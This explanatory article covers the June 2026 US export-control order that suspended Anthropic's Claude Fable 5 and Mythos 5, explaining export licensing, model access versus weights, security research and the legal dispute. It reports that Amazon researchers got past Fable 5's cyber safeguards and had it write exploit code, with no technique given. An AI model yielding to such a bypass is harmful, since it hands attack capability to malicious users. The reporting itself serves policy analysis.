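# Export restrictions on frontier AI models and the line between defensive and offensive cyber research

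## Export licensing, AI model access and security research

Export controls are laws that restrict which goods, software and technical knowledge may leave a country and who may have them abroad. In the United States, the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) runs the controls on items with both civilian and military uses, such as machine tools, computer chips and encryption software. In June 2026, the department applied these controls to two of Anthropic's AI models after a report that users could get around the cybersecurity safeguards of one of them. According to *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*, a client note from the law firm Greenberg Traurig, this was the first known use of US export powers against a particular frontier model, meaning one of the most capable of its time.

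Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 on June 9, 2026, and describes them as the same underlying model with different safeguards. It made Fable 5 generally available, and Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026) reported that the model's safeguards were meant to keep everyday coders from using it to hack infrastructure. Anthropic released Mythos 5 without the cyber safeguards to a small group of security teams and infrastructure providers.

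### How US export licensing works

The Export Administration Regulations (EAR) set the licensing rules under the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 (ECRA). An exporter must first determine whether the EAR cover an item. Under BIS's *Part 734*, which sets the scope of the EAR, an item is "subject to the EAR" if it is in the United States, or if it is of US origin, wherever it is located. Some foreign-made items also count because they contain US components or were produced using US technology. Items include software and "technology", which here means the information needed to develop, produce or use something.

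Published material is mostly not subject to the EAR. Software counts as published once its maker has made it available to the public without restricting further distribution, such as by posting it on an open website. BIS keeps a few exceptions, including certain encryption software and computer files that are ready to run a machine that makes gun frames. Two similar programs can therefore be treated differently under the law only because one company posted its code and the other kept it private.

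Under BIS's *Part 736*, a transaction subject to the EAR needs a license only if the regulations expressly require one. That depends on what the item is, where it is going, who will receive it and what they will do with it. Related conduct, such as financing a weapons project, can matter too. BIS publishes a Commerce Control List of sensitive items, and the exporter checks the item's entry there against a chart of countries. Items subject to the EAR but not on the list are labelled EAR99. These include most consumer goods, and Kansas State University tells its exporters that EAR99 items generally ship without a license unless the destination, end user or end use is prohibited. A machine tool might therefore need a license for one country but not another, and an ordinary pump may need one if the buyer runs a missile programme.

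The rules cover several kinds of movement, and two of them, the in-country transfer and the deemed export, don't cross a border. The examples below follow one invented set of controlled chip designs.

| Term | Meaning | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Export | Sending an item out of the United States by any means, including electronically | A firm in Ohio emails the designs to a customer in Germany |
| Reexport | Sending an item subject to the EAR from one foreign country to another | The German customer forwards the designs to a factory in Brazil |
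| In-country transfer | A change of end user or end use within one foreign country | The Brazilian factory passes the designs to another Brazilian company |
| Deemed export | Releasing controlled technology or source code to a foreign person inside the United States | An engineer in Ohio shows the designs to a colleague on a work visa from India, which counts as an export to India |
| Is-informed letter | A letter by which BIS tells one company that specified exports now need a license | BIS writes to the Ohio firm that it must have a license before sending the designs to anyone in China |

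According to *Deemed exports*, the University of Nevada, Reno's guidance for its staff, the deemed export rule exists because working in a laboratory is an effective way to obtain sensitive technical information. US citizens, green-card holders and people with certain protected statuses are exempt. For everyone else, the "destination" is the country of their most recent citizenship or permanent residency. Two limits on the rule matter for AI. First, it covers technology and source code, the form of a program that people write and read, but BIS expressly excludes object code, the compiled form that a machine runs. Second, it requires a "release", which happens when a foreign person inspects something in a way that reveals technology or source code, or receives either in speech or writing. On the face of that definition, an American company releases nothing when it lets a foreign colleague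 run a finished program without seeing inside it.

An exporter that needs a license applies to BIS. Under *Part 750*, BIS has nine days from registering an application to take a first step, such as approving it, announcing that it intends to refuse it, or sending it to other departments (chiefly Defense, Energy and State). Those departments have 30 days to make a recommendation, and BIS treats silence as no objection. If they disagree, the case can go through three interagency bodies and then to the President. The limit for the whole process is 90 days, but some delays don't count toward it, including checks on the foreign recipient. An applicant facing refusal gets a written notice, has 20 days to respond, and can appeal afterwards. A license covers the items, uses and parties in the application, and BIS may revoke it without notice.

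BIS can also impose a license requirement on a single company by sending it an is-informed letter, without waiting for a rule that applies to everyone. In its guidance to industry, BIS (2024) explains that each letter sets out which items or activities now need a license, how the agency will judge applications and how to submit them. A company that ignores the letter faces the same administrative or criminal penalties as for breaking any other license requirement. Several sections of the EAR set out the grounds for these letters. Under one of them, BIS may require a license because it sees an unacceptable risk that an item will be used for military intelligence in a listed country such as China or Russia. Once notified under that section, an exporter may not proceed any further without a license, even if the goods are already on their way.

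Is-informed letters are attractive because they are fast. Export Compliance Daily's *BIS More Frequently Sending Is-Informed Letters, Lawyer Says* (2023) describes the agency using them to act on emerging technologies before it issues rules, as it did in 2022, when it wrote to chip companies before publishing broad new controls on chip exports to China. The letters can cover items that were not previously controlled. The lawyer in that report saw a drawback, since the restrictions appear on no public list and do not fall equally on everyone. A letter may delay some shipments of a physical product, but a company that provides a continuous online service may have to stop serving the people concerned on the day the letter arrives. The June 2026 order against Anthropic was an is-informed letter.

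### Model weights and model access

A large AI model is stored as a very large file of numbers, called weights, which the developer produces by training. Anyone who has the weights and enough computing power can run the model. They can also copy the file, pass it on, or train the model further until it no longer refuses anything. Some companies let anyone download their models' weights, and these are called open-weight models. Anthropic does not publish the weights of Fable 5 and Mythos 5.

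Model access lets customers use a model without receiving its weights. A user types a request into a website, or a customer's software sends one through a programming interface (an API, a fixed format in which one program can call on another). The servers running the model receive the request and send back the model's answer. Customers could not run the model themselves if the connection closed.

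A developer keeps more control by providing access to a model than by handing over its weights, which it cannot take back. It can cut off access, as Anthropic did when it disabled both models for every customer on the day of the June order. It can also monitor how people use the model. Anthropic keeps records of all traffic on models of this class for 30 days and screens requests with safety classifiers, which are smaller AI systems separate from the model. Someone who stole the weights could run the model without that screening.

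Older export rules suit model weights fairly well because a file of weights, like other controlled items, has a sender, a recipient and a destination. The Commerce Department's first control on advanced AI models, in the AI Diffusion Rule of January 2025, applied to the weights. The Trump administration decided not to enforce that rule, as the law firm Mayer Brown notes on Mondaq, but a provision on foreign-produced weights was still in the printed text of Part 734 in August 2026.

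Remote access to a model is harder to describe as an export. If a user in Toronto asks Fable 5 to review some code, the question and answer cross the border, but the model stays where it was. The user sees neither the model's weights nor its source code. Mayer Brown's lawyers, writing on Mondaq, point to three BIS advisory opinions on cloud computing, from 2009, 2011 and 2014, under which remote use of software is not an export as long as no technology or source code is transferred. Industry has relied widely on those opinions, which are still on the BIS website.

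The recipient is also harder to identify than with a shipment. Greenberg Traurig warns companies that their internal tools, automated agents or sales platforms may have a model built in, and may send it prompts on behalf of whoever is using them. The model's provider then sees one American corporate account, but the user may be an employee in Ohio, a contractor in Poland, or a foreign national in the Ohio office, whose use would raise the deemed export question.

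Access can still cause harm, which gives the government a practical reason to control it. A hostile intelligence service can use a model with strong hacking skills by sending it prompts, so a control on weights alone would leave that route open. Anthropic wrote at launch that models of this class can make cyberattacks substantially easier and cheaper. The EAR already cover more than the delivery of code, since BIS controls a license key, which lets a customer use a piece of software, at the same level as the software. Whether such provisions extend to a prompt and an answer is legally disputed.

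### What security researchers do

Nearly all large programs contain mistakes, some of which, called vulnerabilities, are useful to an attacker. For example, a photo viewer might copy the caption stored in an image file into a space in memory with room for 200 characters, without first checking the caption's length. A longer caption would overwrite memory that the program is using for something else. Most users would never notice, because ordinary captions are short.

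A researcher might find this flaw by reading the code, or by feeding the viewer thousands of damaged files until one crashes it. It is hard to tell the cause from a crash alone, so the researcher usually then makes a proof of concept, which is code, or in this case a specially made image, that triggers the vulnerability on demand and does nothing more. Other people can use it to confirm that the flaw is real. The researcher then reports the flaw to the maker of the viewer, normally in private, so that the maker has time to fix it before attackers learn of it. A known flaw can also receive a CVE ("Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures") number, which identifies it in a public catalogue and lets a hospital, a software vendor and a government agency be sure they are discussing the same flaw.

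The maker fixes the flaw with a patch, which here could be a single line that checks the length of the caption before copying it. The obvious way to test the patch is to open the proof-of-concept image again and see whether the viewer still crashes. A careful tester will also try variations of the image, in case the patch stops only that one file, and check that normal photos still open. The code that demonstrates the flaw therefore helps people repair it as well as warning them about it.

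An exploit is code that uses a vulnerability to do something the system's owner has not allowed. An exploit for the photo viewer would be an image whose overlong caption contains instructions, arranged so that the program carries them out when the victim opens the file. The instructions would make the program send the victim's saved passwords to a stranger. Attackers often need several exploits in a row, such as one to get into a machine and another to gain control of it. Defenders also write exploits and run them on their own test machines to learn how serious a flaw is or whether their alarms go off.

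Much defensive and offensive security work looks the same. A request to find the flaws in a piece of code may come from the person who maintains it or from someone planning to break into the companies that use it, and the list of flaws would be identical. Anthropic makes the same point in explaining its safeguards: queries that help a security professional could be dangerous in the hands of a malicious actor. The two cases differ in who is asking, whose system the code runs on and what happens next. An export licensing officer would ask about these things, under the headings of end user and end use, and can take weeks to decide. An AI provider has an account name and some text, and its filter has to return a decision while the user waits.

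The report that led to the June order involved one of these unclear cases. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), researchers at Amazon prompted Fable 5 to identify several software vulnerabilities and, in one case, to write code showing how an attacker could exploit one. Anthropic calls this routine defensive work. When the government learned of the report, it imposed a license requirement on both models. The disagreement raises two independent questions. The first is whether export law, which was written for things that pass from one holder to another, can cover the use of a model that never leaves its operator's servers. The second is whether anyone can distinguish defensive from offensive security work well enough to permit one and stop the other.

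## The June 2026 order against Fable 5 and Mythos 5

The order was in force for 18 days, from June 12 to June 30, 2026. It came three days after Anthropic released the two models, but officials had been uneasy since before the release. In April, under a programme called Project Glasswing, the company had begun giving an earlier model, Mythos, to selected organizations. It warned that Mythos was too skilled at finding and exploiting software flaws for general release. The first 12 recipients were US technology and financial firms, which were to find and repair flaws in their own software before attackers found them. About 40 more US companies followed.

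Its expansion abroad damaged trust between Anthropic and the government. *The week that changed AI* (Herrera and Nolan, 2026), a Fortune article based on interviews with more than half a dozen people involved, describes how the administration approved a list of 111 organizations, many of them overseas. It cites a Washington Post report that Anthropic later told officials it had added about 50 more. One of the additions was a South Korean telecoms company that the administration suspected of having ties to China. In Axios' *They screwed us* (2026), the White House says it first threatened export controls when it discovered this, a couple of weeks before the order. A source close to Anthropic replied that Anthropic had cut off the telecoms company's access without any such threat. The Post also reported that the National Security Agency was pressing for emergency export controls before Fable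 5 came out.

### Amazon's warning and the calls of June 12

Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5 on Tuesday, June 9. That week, researchers at Amazon, one of Anthropic's largest investors, found a way around Fable 5's safeguards while testing the model, and Amazon told Anthropic. According to Herrera and Nolan, Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, mentioned the finding on Thursday during a White House call about something else. Officials encouraged him to take it to Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, who was leading the response to Mythos because AI-powered attacks could threaten the financial system. Jassy spoke to Bessent the same day and said he was also worried about the cyber capabilities of other companies' models.

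Other accounts differ on the details. Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* reports that Amazon and at least five other companies called senior officials on Thursday evening and Friday morning. The newsletter writer thezvi quotes two more versions in *The Once And Future Fable #3*. A White House official told Wired that Jassy called Bessent on Friday, while the Financial Times' sources said Jassy had raised broad concerns about frontier models and had not focused on Anthropic. Amazon says it does not discuss such conversations with governments.

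On Friday, June 12, officials spent hours trying to persuade Anthropic to pull the model, one of them told Axios. An Anthropic source told Axios that the government called at 1 pm Eastern and gave the company 90 minutes to take down both models because of a "national security threat", without giving further details. If that account is right, the deadline passed at 2:30 pm, nearly three hours before the government acted.

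The letter arrived at 5:21 pm, according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026). By about 10 pm, the company had taken both models offline for all customers worldwide. Its other models stayed available.

### What the letter required

Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick signed the letter and addressed it to Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive. Bloomberg published it on June 16, according to Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?*. News Times' *Lutnick’s letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026) reprints the central sentence from Bloomberg's report, in which Lutnick told Anthropic to apply for an "individually-validated license" before any export, reexport or in-country transfer of the models. The requirement covered transfers "to any destination worldwide or to any 'foreign person' wherever located" and expressly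 included deemed exports.

HEAL Security's *U.S. Commerce Dept Imposes Export Controls on Anthropic’s Claude Mythos 5* (2026) summarizes the terms more fully. The rule on deemed exports covered Anthropic's own foreign employees. The company had to apply through BIS's ordinary online portal and mention the letter in its application. The requirement would last until BIS sent another letter changing or cancelling it.

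Lutnick warned of criminal and civil penalties if Anthropic did not comply. BIS's recent civil cases suggest how large the civil penalties could be. *FY27 BIS Budget* (Kessler, 2026), the BIS head's prepared statement to Congress, lists a $252 million settlement with Applied Materials over illegally rerouted chipmaking equipment and a $95 million penalty on Cadence Design Systems over chip design software.

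Lutnick cited powers over emerging technologies and over exports that could reach foreign military intelligence services, but did not explain why the restrictions were necessary or mention Amazon, a jailbreak or any particular foreign user. Anthropic therefore had to infer from its conversations with officials what it needed to fix.

### Why Americans lost access too

The order did not stop Americans in the United States from using Fable 5. Anthropic says it shut down access globally because the order took effect immediately and the company had no reliable way to verify nationality in real time.

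Blocking foreign internet addresses would not have been enough. A student in Boston who paid for Fable 5 with an American bank card could have been a US citizen, a green-card holder or a French citizen on a student visa. Anthropic would have needed a license only for the French citizen, but the card and internet address would have looked the same in all three cases. Anthropic would have had to collect and check its users' immigration documents that evening, at the risk of prosecution for mistakes.

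Getting a license would have been no quicker. The ordinary process allows up to 90 days for a decision, which suits a shipment to one factory, but Anthropic said it had deployed Fable 5 to hundreds of millions of people. The company's foreign employees also lost the right to work with the models, which would have made it harder to keep even a reduced service running.

Lutnick seems to have understood this. The Wall Street Journal, in a passage quoted by thezvi, cited people familiar with a call between Lutnick and Amodei that evening. They said Amodei told Lutnick the order meant "we can't have the model out", and Lutnick answered, "That's the point." If this account is accurate, the nationality rule was intended to take the models off the market, including for Americans.

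The administration rejected British Prime Minister Keir Starmer's request to exempt British nationals and companies from the order. One US official called exempting any country, even a close ally, "completely illogical".

### Two accounts of June 12

The administration at first gave no official explanation. Its side came mainly from unnamed officials and from David Sacks, co-chair of the President's Council of Advisors on Science and Technology and formerly the administration's AI czar. On June 13, Sacks posted a long account on X, which he introduced as what he believed to be true after conversations with people inside and outside government. He did not claim to have been on the calls. Tom's Hardware's *US government warned Anthropic that Fable 5 had been jailbroken* (2026) summarizes the post in detail. Anthropic's side came from its June 12 statement and from people close to the company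 who spoke to reporters.

| Point in dispute | Sacks and other officials | Anthropic and people close to it |
|---|---|---|
| The release of Fable 5 | Anthropic knew that a jailbreak was possible and released the model anyway | Anthropic told the government about the release in advance and had its approval |
| What the government asked for | Fix the jailbreak or withdraw the model | Take both models down within 90 minutes |
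| What evidence it gave | A trusted partner of both sides had come forward with a jailbreak | The government described a narrow jailbreak verbally, and the letter contained no specifics |
| How Anthropic responded | Amodei refused to fix the jailbreak or withdraw the model | The company explained why the finding was minor and did not refuse to resolve it |
| How serious the jailbreak was | A bypass that lets someone operate a cyberweapon is serious | Other public models could do the same things without a bypass |

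Anthropic's own warnings give Sacks's argument much of its force. The company had said that Mythos was too dangerous for general release, and Fable 5 was the same underlying model with safeguards. An official who took those warnings seriously could reasonably want any hole in the safeguards closed before finding out how much an attacker could get through it. Sacks called this a "reasonable safety request" in a passage that Reece (2026) quotes, and said the administration had acted "reluctantly". A source familiar with the government's thinking told Axios that the order would never have happened if Anthropic had moved to fix the problem or pause access. A senior official accused Anthropic of "recklessness" in Fox Business' *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models*.

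Anthropic replied that if one narrow jailbreak justified a recall, no developer could release a new frontier model. It said that every safeguard in the industry is vulnerable to narrow jailbreaks, which unlock one behavior, and that no tester had found a universal jailbreak of Fable 5, one that would unlock a whole class of behaviors. It also said that the government should be able to block unsafe releases, but through a process set out in law, with clear rules and technical evidence.

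The two accounts of the refusal are closer than they first appear. Both sides agree that before the letter arrived, the government asked Anthropic to act. Anthropic took Fable 5 down only after it came. People on Anthropic's side say the company spent the time arguing that the jailbreak was simple and that other models could do as much. They did not mention an offer to pause the model while the two sides looked into the problem. Officials who wanted the model offline would have heard these arguments as a refusal, even if the company was willing to keep working on the problem.

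Anthropic probably knew what the jailbreak was, despite its complaint about missing details. By the night of June 12, it had reviewed a demonstration of the technique and a report that it believed was the basis of the order. According to Herrera and Nolan, Amazon had also told Anthropic about its finding. Anthropic probably did not know why the government considered the jailbreak a national security threat or what fix the government would accept.

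The claim of government approval is harder to assess. A person close to Anthropic told the Miami Herald that the company had tested Fable 5 with the government and received approval to deploy it. Axios' source said only that Anthropic had notified the government several times and that the government did not object. An executive order of June 2 had called for a voluntary system of government testing before release, but agencies were still designing it. Officials may have raised no objection without thinking they had approved anything.

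Concerns about China may also have contributed to the order. *White House's export limits on Anthropic linked to concerns about Chinese access* (Albergotti, 2026) cites a person familiar with the matter, who said the White House acted partly because it suspected a China-linked group had used Mythos. Anthropic said officials did not raise this in their conversations about the jailbreak and the export controls. According to thezvi, The Verge later traced the suspicion to the earlier telecoms case. That case could have made officials less willing to accept Anthropic's assurances on June 12, even if it gave them no new evidence about Fable 5.

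Anthropic was already in a separate dispute with the administration over its refusal to let the Pentagon use its models for domestic mass surveillance or autonomous weapons. The Pentagon then labelled the company a "supply chain risk", which excluded it from military work, and Anthropic sued. Senator Mark Warner, the senior Democrat on the Senate Intelligence Committee, called the designation "punitive overreach" when a judge blocked it in March (Office of Sen. Warner, *Warner Welcomes Court Pausing Hegseth’s Designation of Anthropic*, 2026). The dispute gave critics a reason to doubt the motive for the June order. Sacks and a White House official both said the two matters were unrelated, and nobody has produced direct evidence of a connection.

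### The exemption, the withdrawal and the return

Anthropic's technical staff flew to Washington that weekend and met officials at the Commerce Department on June 15. The talks had reached an impasse by June 16, according to Herrera and Nolan, but continued and produced a partial settlement ten days later.

On June 26, Lutnick wrote to Tom Brown, Anthropic's chief compute officer, that there had been "significant progress" and that appropriate safeguards were in place for some users. Under the terms quoted in Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos*, Anthropic no longer needed a license to give Mythos 5 to the organizations on an attached list, all in the United States, or to their foreign employees. The approved organizations therefore did not need to check their employees' nationalities. Anthropic's own foreign employees could also use Mythos 5 again.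 Lutnick kept the right to change the list at any time and to reconsider the arrangement if circumstances changed.

Fable 5 remained under the full restriction, even though it had stronger safeguards than Mythos 5 and could do less harm. Anthropic supplied Mythos 5 only to organizations that it and the government could identify, whereas anyone could sign up for Fable 5. The government evidently trusted known users more than a safeguard it had just seen someone get around.

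Four days later, on June 30, Lutnick withdrew the June 12 controls. He cited a new BIS evaluation of the "diversion risks", the danger that the models would reach the wrong hands. Fox Business' *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions* quotes him as saying that exports, reexports and transfers of "the Mythos or Fable models" no longer needed a license. Fable 5 returned to users worldwide on July 1.

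Sources disagree about whether this decision fully lifted the restriction on Mythos 5. S&P Global (2026) describes the restriction as partially reversed, and Anthropic wrote on June 30 that it had restored Mythos 5 for a set of US organizations and was still coordinating with the government to restore access for its other partners. The Office of Sen. Warner (2026) says the restriction was fully lifted. Warner's office is right on the legal point, because the June 30 letter, as quoted in Cybersecurity News' *U.S. Lifts Export Controls on Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* (2026), covers both models and does not list approved users. The remaining limits on Mythos 5 came from Anthropic's own restricted release, which it was managing in consultation with officials. Anthropic could have given the model to a German bank on July 1 without a license, but it chose to settle such cases with the government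 first.

The settlement also included promises about future models. In his June 26 letter, Lutnick noted that Anthropic had committed to work with the government on "protocols and standards and releases". On June 30, Anthropic published its own list, promising to give officials early access to its most capable models and their safeguards, notify them quickly of significant jailbreaks, provide staff and computing power for joint research, and work toward a common testing standard for the industry. By then it had also trained a new classifier to block the technique in Amazon's report. Lutnick wrote on X that the government had spent the two weeks ensuring Fable's "alignment" with US interests, according to Bove (2026), in *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*. Neither side has published a test that the new safeguards had to pass, so other developers cannot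 tell which of these steps persuaded the department.

### Congress's questions and Kessler's answers

On June 18, while the models were still offline, House Democrats Sam Liccardo and Ted Lieu and House Republicans Jay Obernolte and Scott Franklin sent Lutnick a letter asking him to explain the decision. The letter, *Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations* (Office of Rep. Liccardo, 2026), contained 12 questions.

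The members asked which legal powers the department had relied on and whether it had followed the interagency and public notice process for controlling an emerging technology. They asked for the facts behind the finding of a military intelligence risk, the technical tests that supported it, and the names of the people who ran them. They also asked whether other models, including open-weight ones, had the same capability, and whether the department had judged every model by the same standard.

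On the dispute over June 12, the members asked when officials first raised their concerns with the developer, whether officials requested a voluntary pause or repair, and how long they waited before issuing the order. The members also asked whether the developer had seen the facts and had a chance to respond. The remaining questions covered the criteria and timetable for lifting the restriction or granting a license, who would decide, and whether other developers had received or would receive similar letters.

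The members requested an answer by June 26. The department does not appear to have published one, but Jeffrey Kessler, the Under Secretary of Commerce who heads BIS, gave some answers when he testified to the House Foreign Affairs Committee on July 14. The hearing was about his budget, and his prepared statement did not mention the Anthropic letter, but members raised it.

Kessler said the letter had not gone through an interagency review and had not needed one, because BIS does not necessarily consult other departments on is-informed letters as it does on license applications. His explanation covers BIS's usual practice with such letters, but not the House members' narrower question about the process the law sets out for emerging technologies.

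Pramila Jayapal, a Democrat, asked about the reports that Jassy had prompted the order. Kessler would not confirm or deny that Jassy had raised concerns, but told her, "It wasn't based on a phone call." He said the letter was based on "our evaluation of the risks of the dissemination of the model". When she pressed him on whether BIS had done its own analysis, he pointed to the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the Commerce Department body that tests frontier models.

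His answer could be true even if Amazon's warning determined the timing. Officials had known about Mythos's abilities since April and could have assessed the danger of its spread well before June, but they had at most a day or so to assess the jailbreak. Anthropic reports that CAISI's researchers have tested Fable 5's original and new safeguards and consider both extraordinarily strong. This is Anthropic's account, and even a strong safeguard may not be enough for a very dangerous model. Without the government's evaluation, outsiders cannot tell what officials concluded about the jailbreak or how much it mattered to the decision.

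Members of both parties were uneasy about the method. Gregory Meeks, the committee's senior Democrat, objected that the administration was making major policy through private letters to individual companies instead of public rules for everyone. Kessler expected more rules on the release of frontier models. Asked whether the administration would set public standards for the whole industry, he said, "I think that's going to happen" (Swift, 2026, *Export limits on Anthropic LLMs a step toward industry standards*).

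Until then, Kessler said, companies should follow the June 2 executive order, which lets developers voluntarily give the government access to a model for up to 30 days before release. Ami Bera, another Democrat, asked how the government could make the next company come forward. Kessler answered that companies now knew BIS had "tools at our disposal to limit the dissemination of the models" if they did not come forward. A developer can still decline, but the Anthropic order suggests that BIS could then restrict its model.

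On June 26, the day of Anthropic's partial exemption, OpenAI released its new GPT-5.6 models only to a small group of partners whose names it had shared with the government. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) says that OpenAI did this at the government's request and quotes the company calling it a "short-term step". Such a request does not impose a license requirement, and it does not show that OpenAI received an is-informed letter. It is unknown whether any other developer has received one since June, and the public would learn of another letter only if an official or the company disclosed it.

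## Whether giving access to a model is an export

Export law governs transfers of sensitive technology. Bloomberg Law's *Lutnick’s Anthropic Crackdown Claims New Power Over AI Models* (2026) described Lutnick's order as extending the law to the "mere usage" of a model. No court has ruled on whether the law allows this.

To defend the order, the government would have to show that a model is an item subject to the EAR and that answering a user's prompt exports or releases it. It would also need a legal power broad enough for a worldwide license requirement. Lutnick cited section 4817(b)(1) of ECRA, on emerging technologies, and section 744.22(b) of the EAR, on foreign military intelligence. Only one of these needs to be valid, but neither helps the government if no export took place. The department has not published its legal reasoning, so the best arguments for its side come from outside lawyers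 and the rules themselves.

### Whether a model is a controlled item

ECRA defines "technology" as information "necessary" for the development, production or use of something else. Instructions for casting a turbine blade qualify because a factory needs them to make the blade.

Model weights fit this definition fairly well. In *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*, the law professor Rozenshtein (2026) considers them the clearest case because they are the technology itself. A control on weights would have applied to the foreign employees at Anthropic who handle the files, but not to ordinary customers, who never receive them.

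Lutnick's requirement applied to the models themselves. Mayer Brown's lawyers write on Mondaq that Commerce had never before treated a model, as opposed to its weights or source code, as controlled technology. The EAR's definition of technology has included the word "models" since at least 1996, but that was long before anything like Fable 5 existed.

The lawyers' main objection is that Lutnick did not name any item that the two models are necessary to develop, produce or use. They add that the EAR use the word "required" where the statute has "necessary", although Rozenshtein quotes the EAR as using "necessary" too. The letter has the same gap under either word. The government could fill that gap by pointing to a hacking tool already on the control list and showing that Fable 5 can write one. But a skilled programmer can write such a tool without Fable 5, so a court would have to decide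 whether "necessary" can mean merely "very helpful".

The government could more easily argue that a model is software. The EAR cover software in the United States whether or not anyone needs it to make something else. The military-intelligence section also applies to any item subject to the EAR, so the model would not have to be on the Commerce Control List. This argument would probably be enough to bring Fable 5 within the regulations.

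Calling the model software would create a different problem for the government, because the deemed export rule covers only technology and source code. A finished model is more like object code, since people can run it but cannot read it. The software argument would therefore help the government show that giving access to a user in Toronto is an export, but it would weaken the case that giving access to a French student in Boston is a deemed export.

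Harvard Law Review suggests that even then, Anthropic could have defended itself under the exception for published software because Fable 5 was so widely available. The argument looks weak, since that exception is for software that people may freely pass on, and Anthropic's customers had no copy of the model.

### Whether answering a prompt is an export

The three BIS advisory opinions on cloud computing are letters to companies that asked how export rules apply to software and computing power on someone else's servers.

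In January 2009, a company asked BIS whether the EAR covered renting out computing power. It also asked whether the provider counted as an exporter and had to find out its customers' nationality. BIS replied that the service was not subject to the EAR because the provider was "not shipping or transmitting any commodity, software, or technology to the user", as quoted by the software industry group BSA (2023). The lawyer DeButts (2014) explains that a customer who used the rented machines to send a controlled file abroad would be the exporter.

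The second opinion, from January 2011, dealt with a cloud provider's foreign IT staff, who might see controlled files stored by customers. According to National Law Review's *Cloud Based Export Compliance*, the provider makes no deemed export in that situation, because it is not the exporter of its customers' files.

BIS's November 2014 opinion is the closest to the Anthropic case. A company described to BIS an online store whose customers used full-featured programs in the cloud without downloading them. According to DeButts's summary, BIS answered that such access is not an export of the software. Fable 5 works in much the same way, since its customers download only the model's answers.

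BIS's opinions answered particular companies about particular services, so they leave the government some room to treat other services differently. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Cloud Computing* (2013) noted this limit in the first two opinions. National Law Review warns that a provider may still make a deemed export if its service also sends software, technical data or technical assistance to a foreign user.

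A language model arguably does this. The provider in the 2009 opinion rented out machines on which customers ran their own programs and got back their own results, whereas Fable 5 produces new material. If a user in another country asks it for code that breaks into a particular kind of server and receives that code, the code has crossed the border from Anthropic's system. Rozenshtein suggests that the EAR could cover such answers by treating them as information necessary to develop or use equipment and software for cyberattacks. The government could then easily prove a release, because the user would have the text.

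This argument would support a control on certain answers, but Lutnick restricted all of them. Most answers, such as those about spreadsheets or travel plans, contain no controlled technology. The Harvard Law Review points out that Lutnick did not mention individual answers or any controlled item they might help someone build. BIS had also stated in a 2016 rule that theoretical or potential access to technology is not a release. A user who might ask for attack code and get past the safeguards has only potential access to it.

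The government could reply that it had to stop every answer because Anthropic could not reliably stop the dangerous ones. Rozenshtein thinks a blanket ban would need this justification. The legal case would then depend partly on how well the safeguards worked, which is what Anthropic and the government disagreed about.

Harvard Law Review expects the government to argue from distillation as well, which means asking a model a huge number of questions and using the answers to train another model. Anthropic has often warned that Chinese laboratories such as DeepSeek have copied its models' abilities this way, and the government could quote those warnings in court. If a foreign company can obtain many of Fable 5's abilities by questioning it, then giving that company access resembles slowly transferring the model.

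The rules for ordinary software count against treating access to a model as a release on the grounds that users can distill it. A determined engineer can work backwards from object code to something like the source code, yet BIS does not treat showing object code to a foreign person as a deemed export. Distillation is even further from a release than reverse engineering, because the copier produces new weights without ever seeing the originals. The EAR define a release by what technology or source code the foreign person learns, although national security officials may reasonably care more about the copied ability than about the weights themselves.

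A court would therefore have to decide whether BIS may abandon its position on cloud software, and whether it may do so in a letter that did not mention the change. Courts sometimes defer to an agency's reading of its own unclear regulation, but they are less willing to when the reading is new and surprises the regulated company. BIS still had three opinions on its website that supported its earlier position, which makes remote access the weakest part of the government's case.

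### The bill on remote access

The House of Representatives passed the Remote Access Security Act on January 12, 2026, by 369 votes to 22, according to Crowell & Moring's *House Passes Remote Access Security Act to Limit Adversaries' Remote Access* (2026). The bill would expressly allow BIS to license remote access to controlled items and penalize violations, as it already can for exports. According to Baker McKenzie's *US House Passes Remote Access Security Act*, this power would apply only where the use of the item could pose a "serious risk" to US national security or foreign policy.

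The bill had not become law when Lutnick sent his letter. On June 23, PolicySoup's *Remote Access Security Act* listed the bill as referred to the Senate Banking Committee, and two days later FDD Action was still urging its passage in *H.R. 2683 / S. 3519, Remote Access Security Act* (2026).

Critics of the order treat the bill as evidence that BIS lacks the power now. Mayer Brown (2026) argues that Congress would have no reason to consider the bill if existing law already covered remote access. The Senate sponsors made a slightly weaker claim, that ECRA does not "explicitly" address the subject, so it may do so implicitly (Office of Sen. McCormick, *Senators McCormick and Wyden Introduces Remote Access Security Act*, 2025). Legislators also sometimes write bills to settle a doubt about existing law. A vote by one chamber in 2026 is limited evidence of what Congress meant in 2018. The cloud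 opinions are better evidence for the critics because they record how BIS read the rules.

The bill defines remote access broadly. According to Congress Docket's summary, the definition covers a foreign person who uses a network to reach an item from anywhere other than the item's physical location. BIS could add other kinds of access by regulation. The sponsors mainly wanted to stop Chinese companies from renting advanced chips that they are not allowed to buy, but the definition would also cover models if a model counts as an item.

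The following table applies the different positions to four invented users.

| User | BIS's established approach | June 12 letter | Remote Access Security Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| An Indian engineer in San Francisco who works directly with Anthropic's weights | Probably a release of technology | License needed | BIS could require a license |
| A French student in Boston who sends Fable 5 a prompt | No release | License needed | BIS could require a license if the server is elsewhere |
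| A Canadian programmer in Toronto who sends the same prompt | No export | License needed | BIS could require a license |
| A US citizen who sends it while on holiday in Paris | No export | License apparently needed, because the letter covered every destination | Not covered unless BIS widens the definition, because the user is not a foreign person |

### Whether Commerce could act without public notice

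Section 4817 of ECRA covers emerging and foundational technologies that are essential to national security. Under its first part, several agencies work together to identify these technologies, and the public can comment. Commerce then sets controls on them. Section 4817(b)(1) lets Commerce use interim controls, such as informing a person that an export needs a license.

That example describes an is-informed letter almost exactly, which makes it the government's best argument here. An interim control would also be of little use if Commerce had to finish a public consultation first, because a company can release a new model to millions of people in a day, and a foreign intelligence service could start using it that day.

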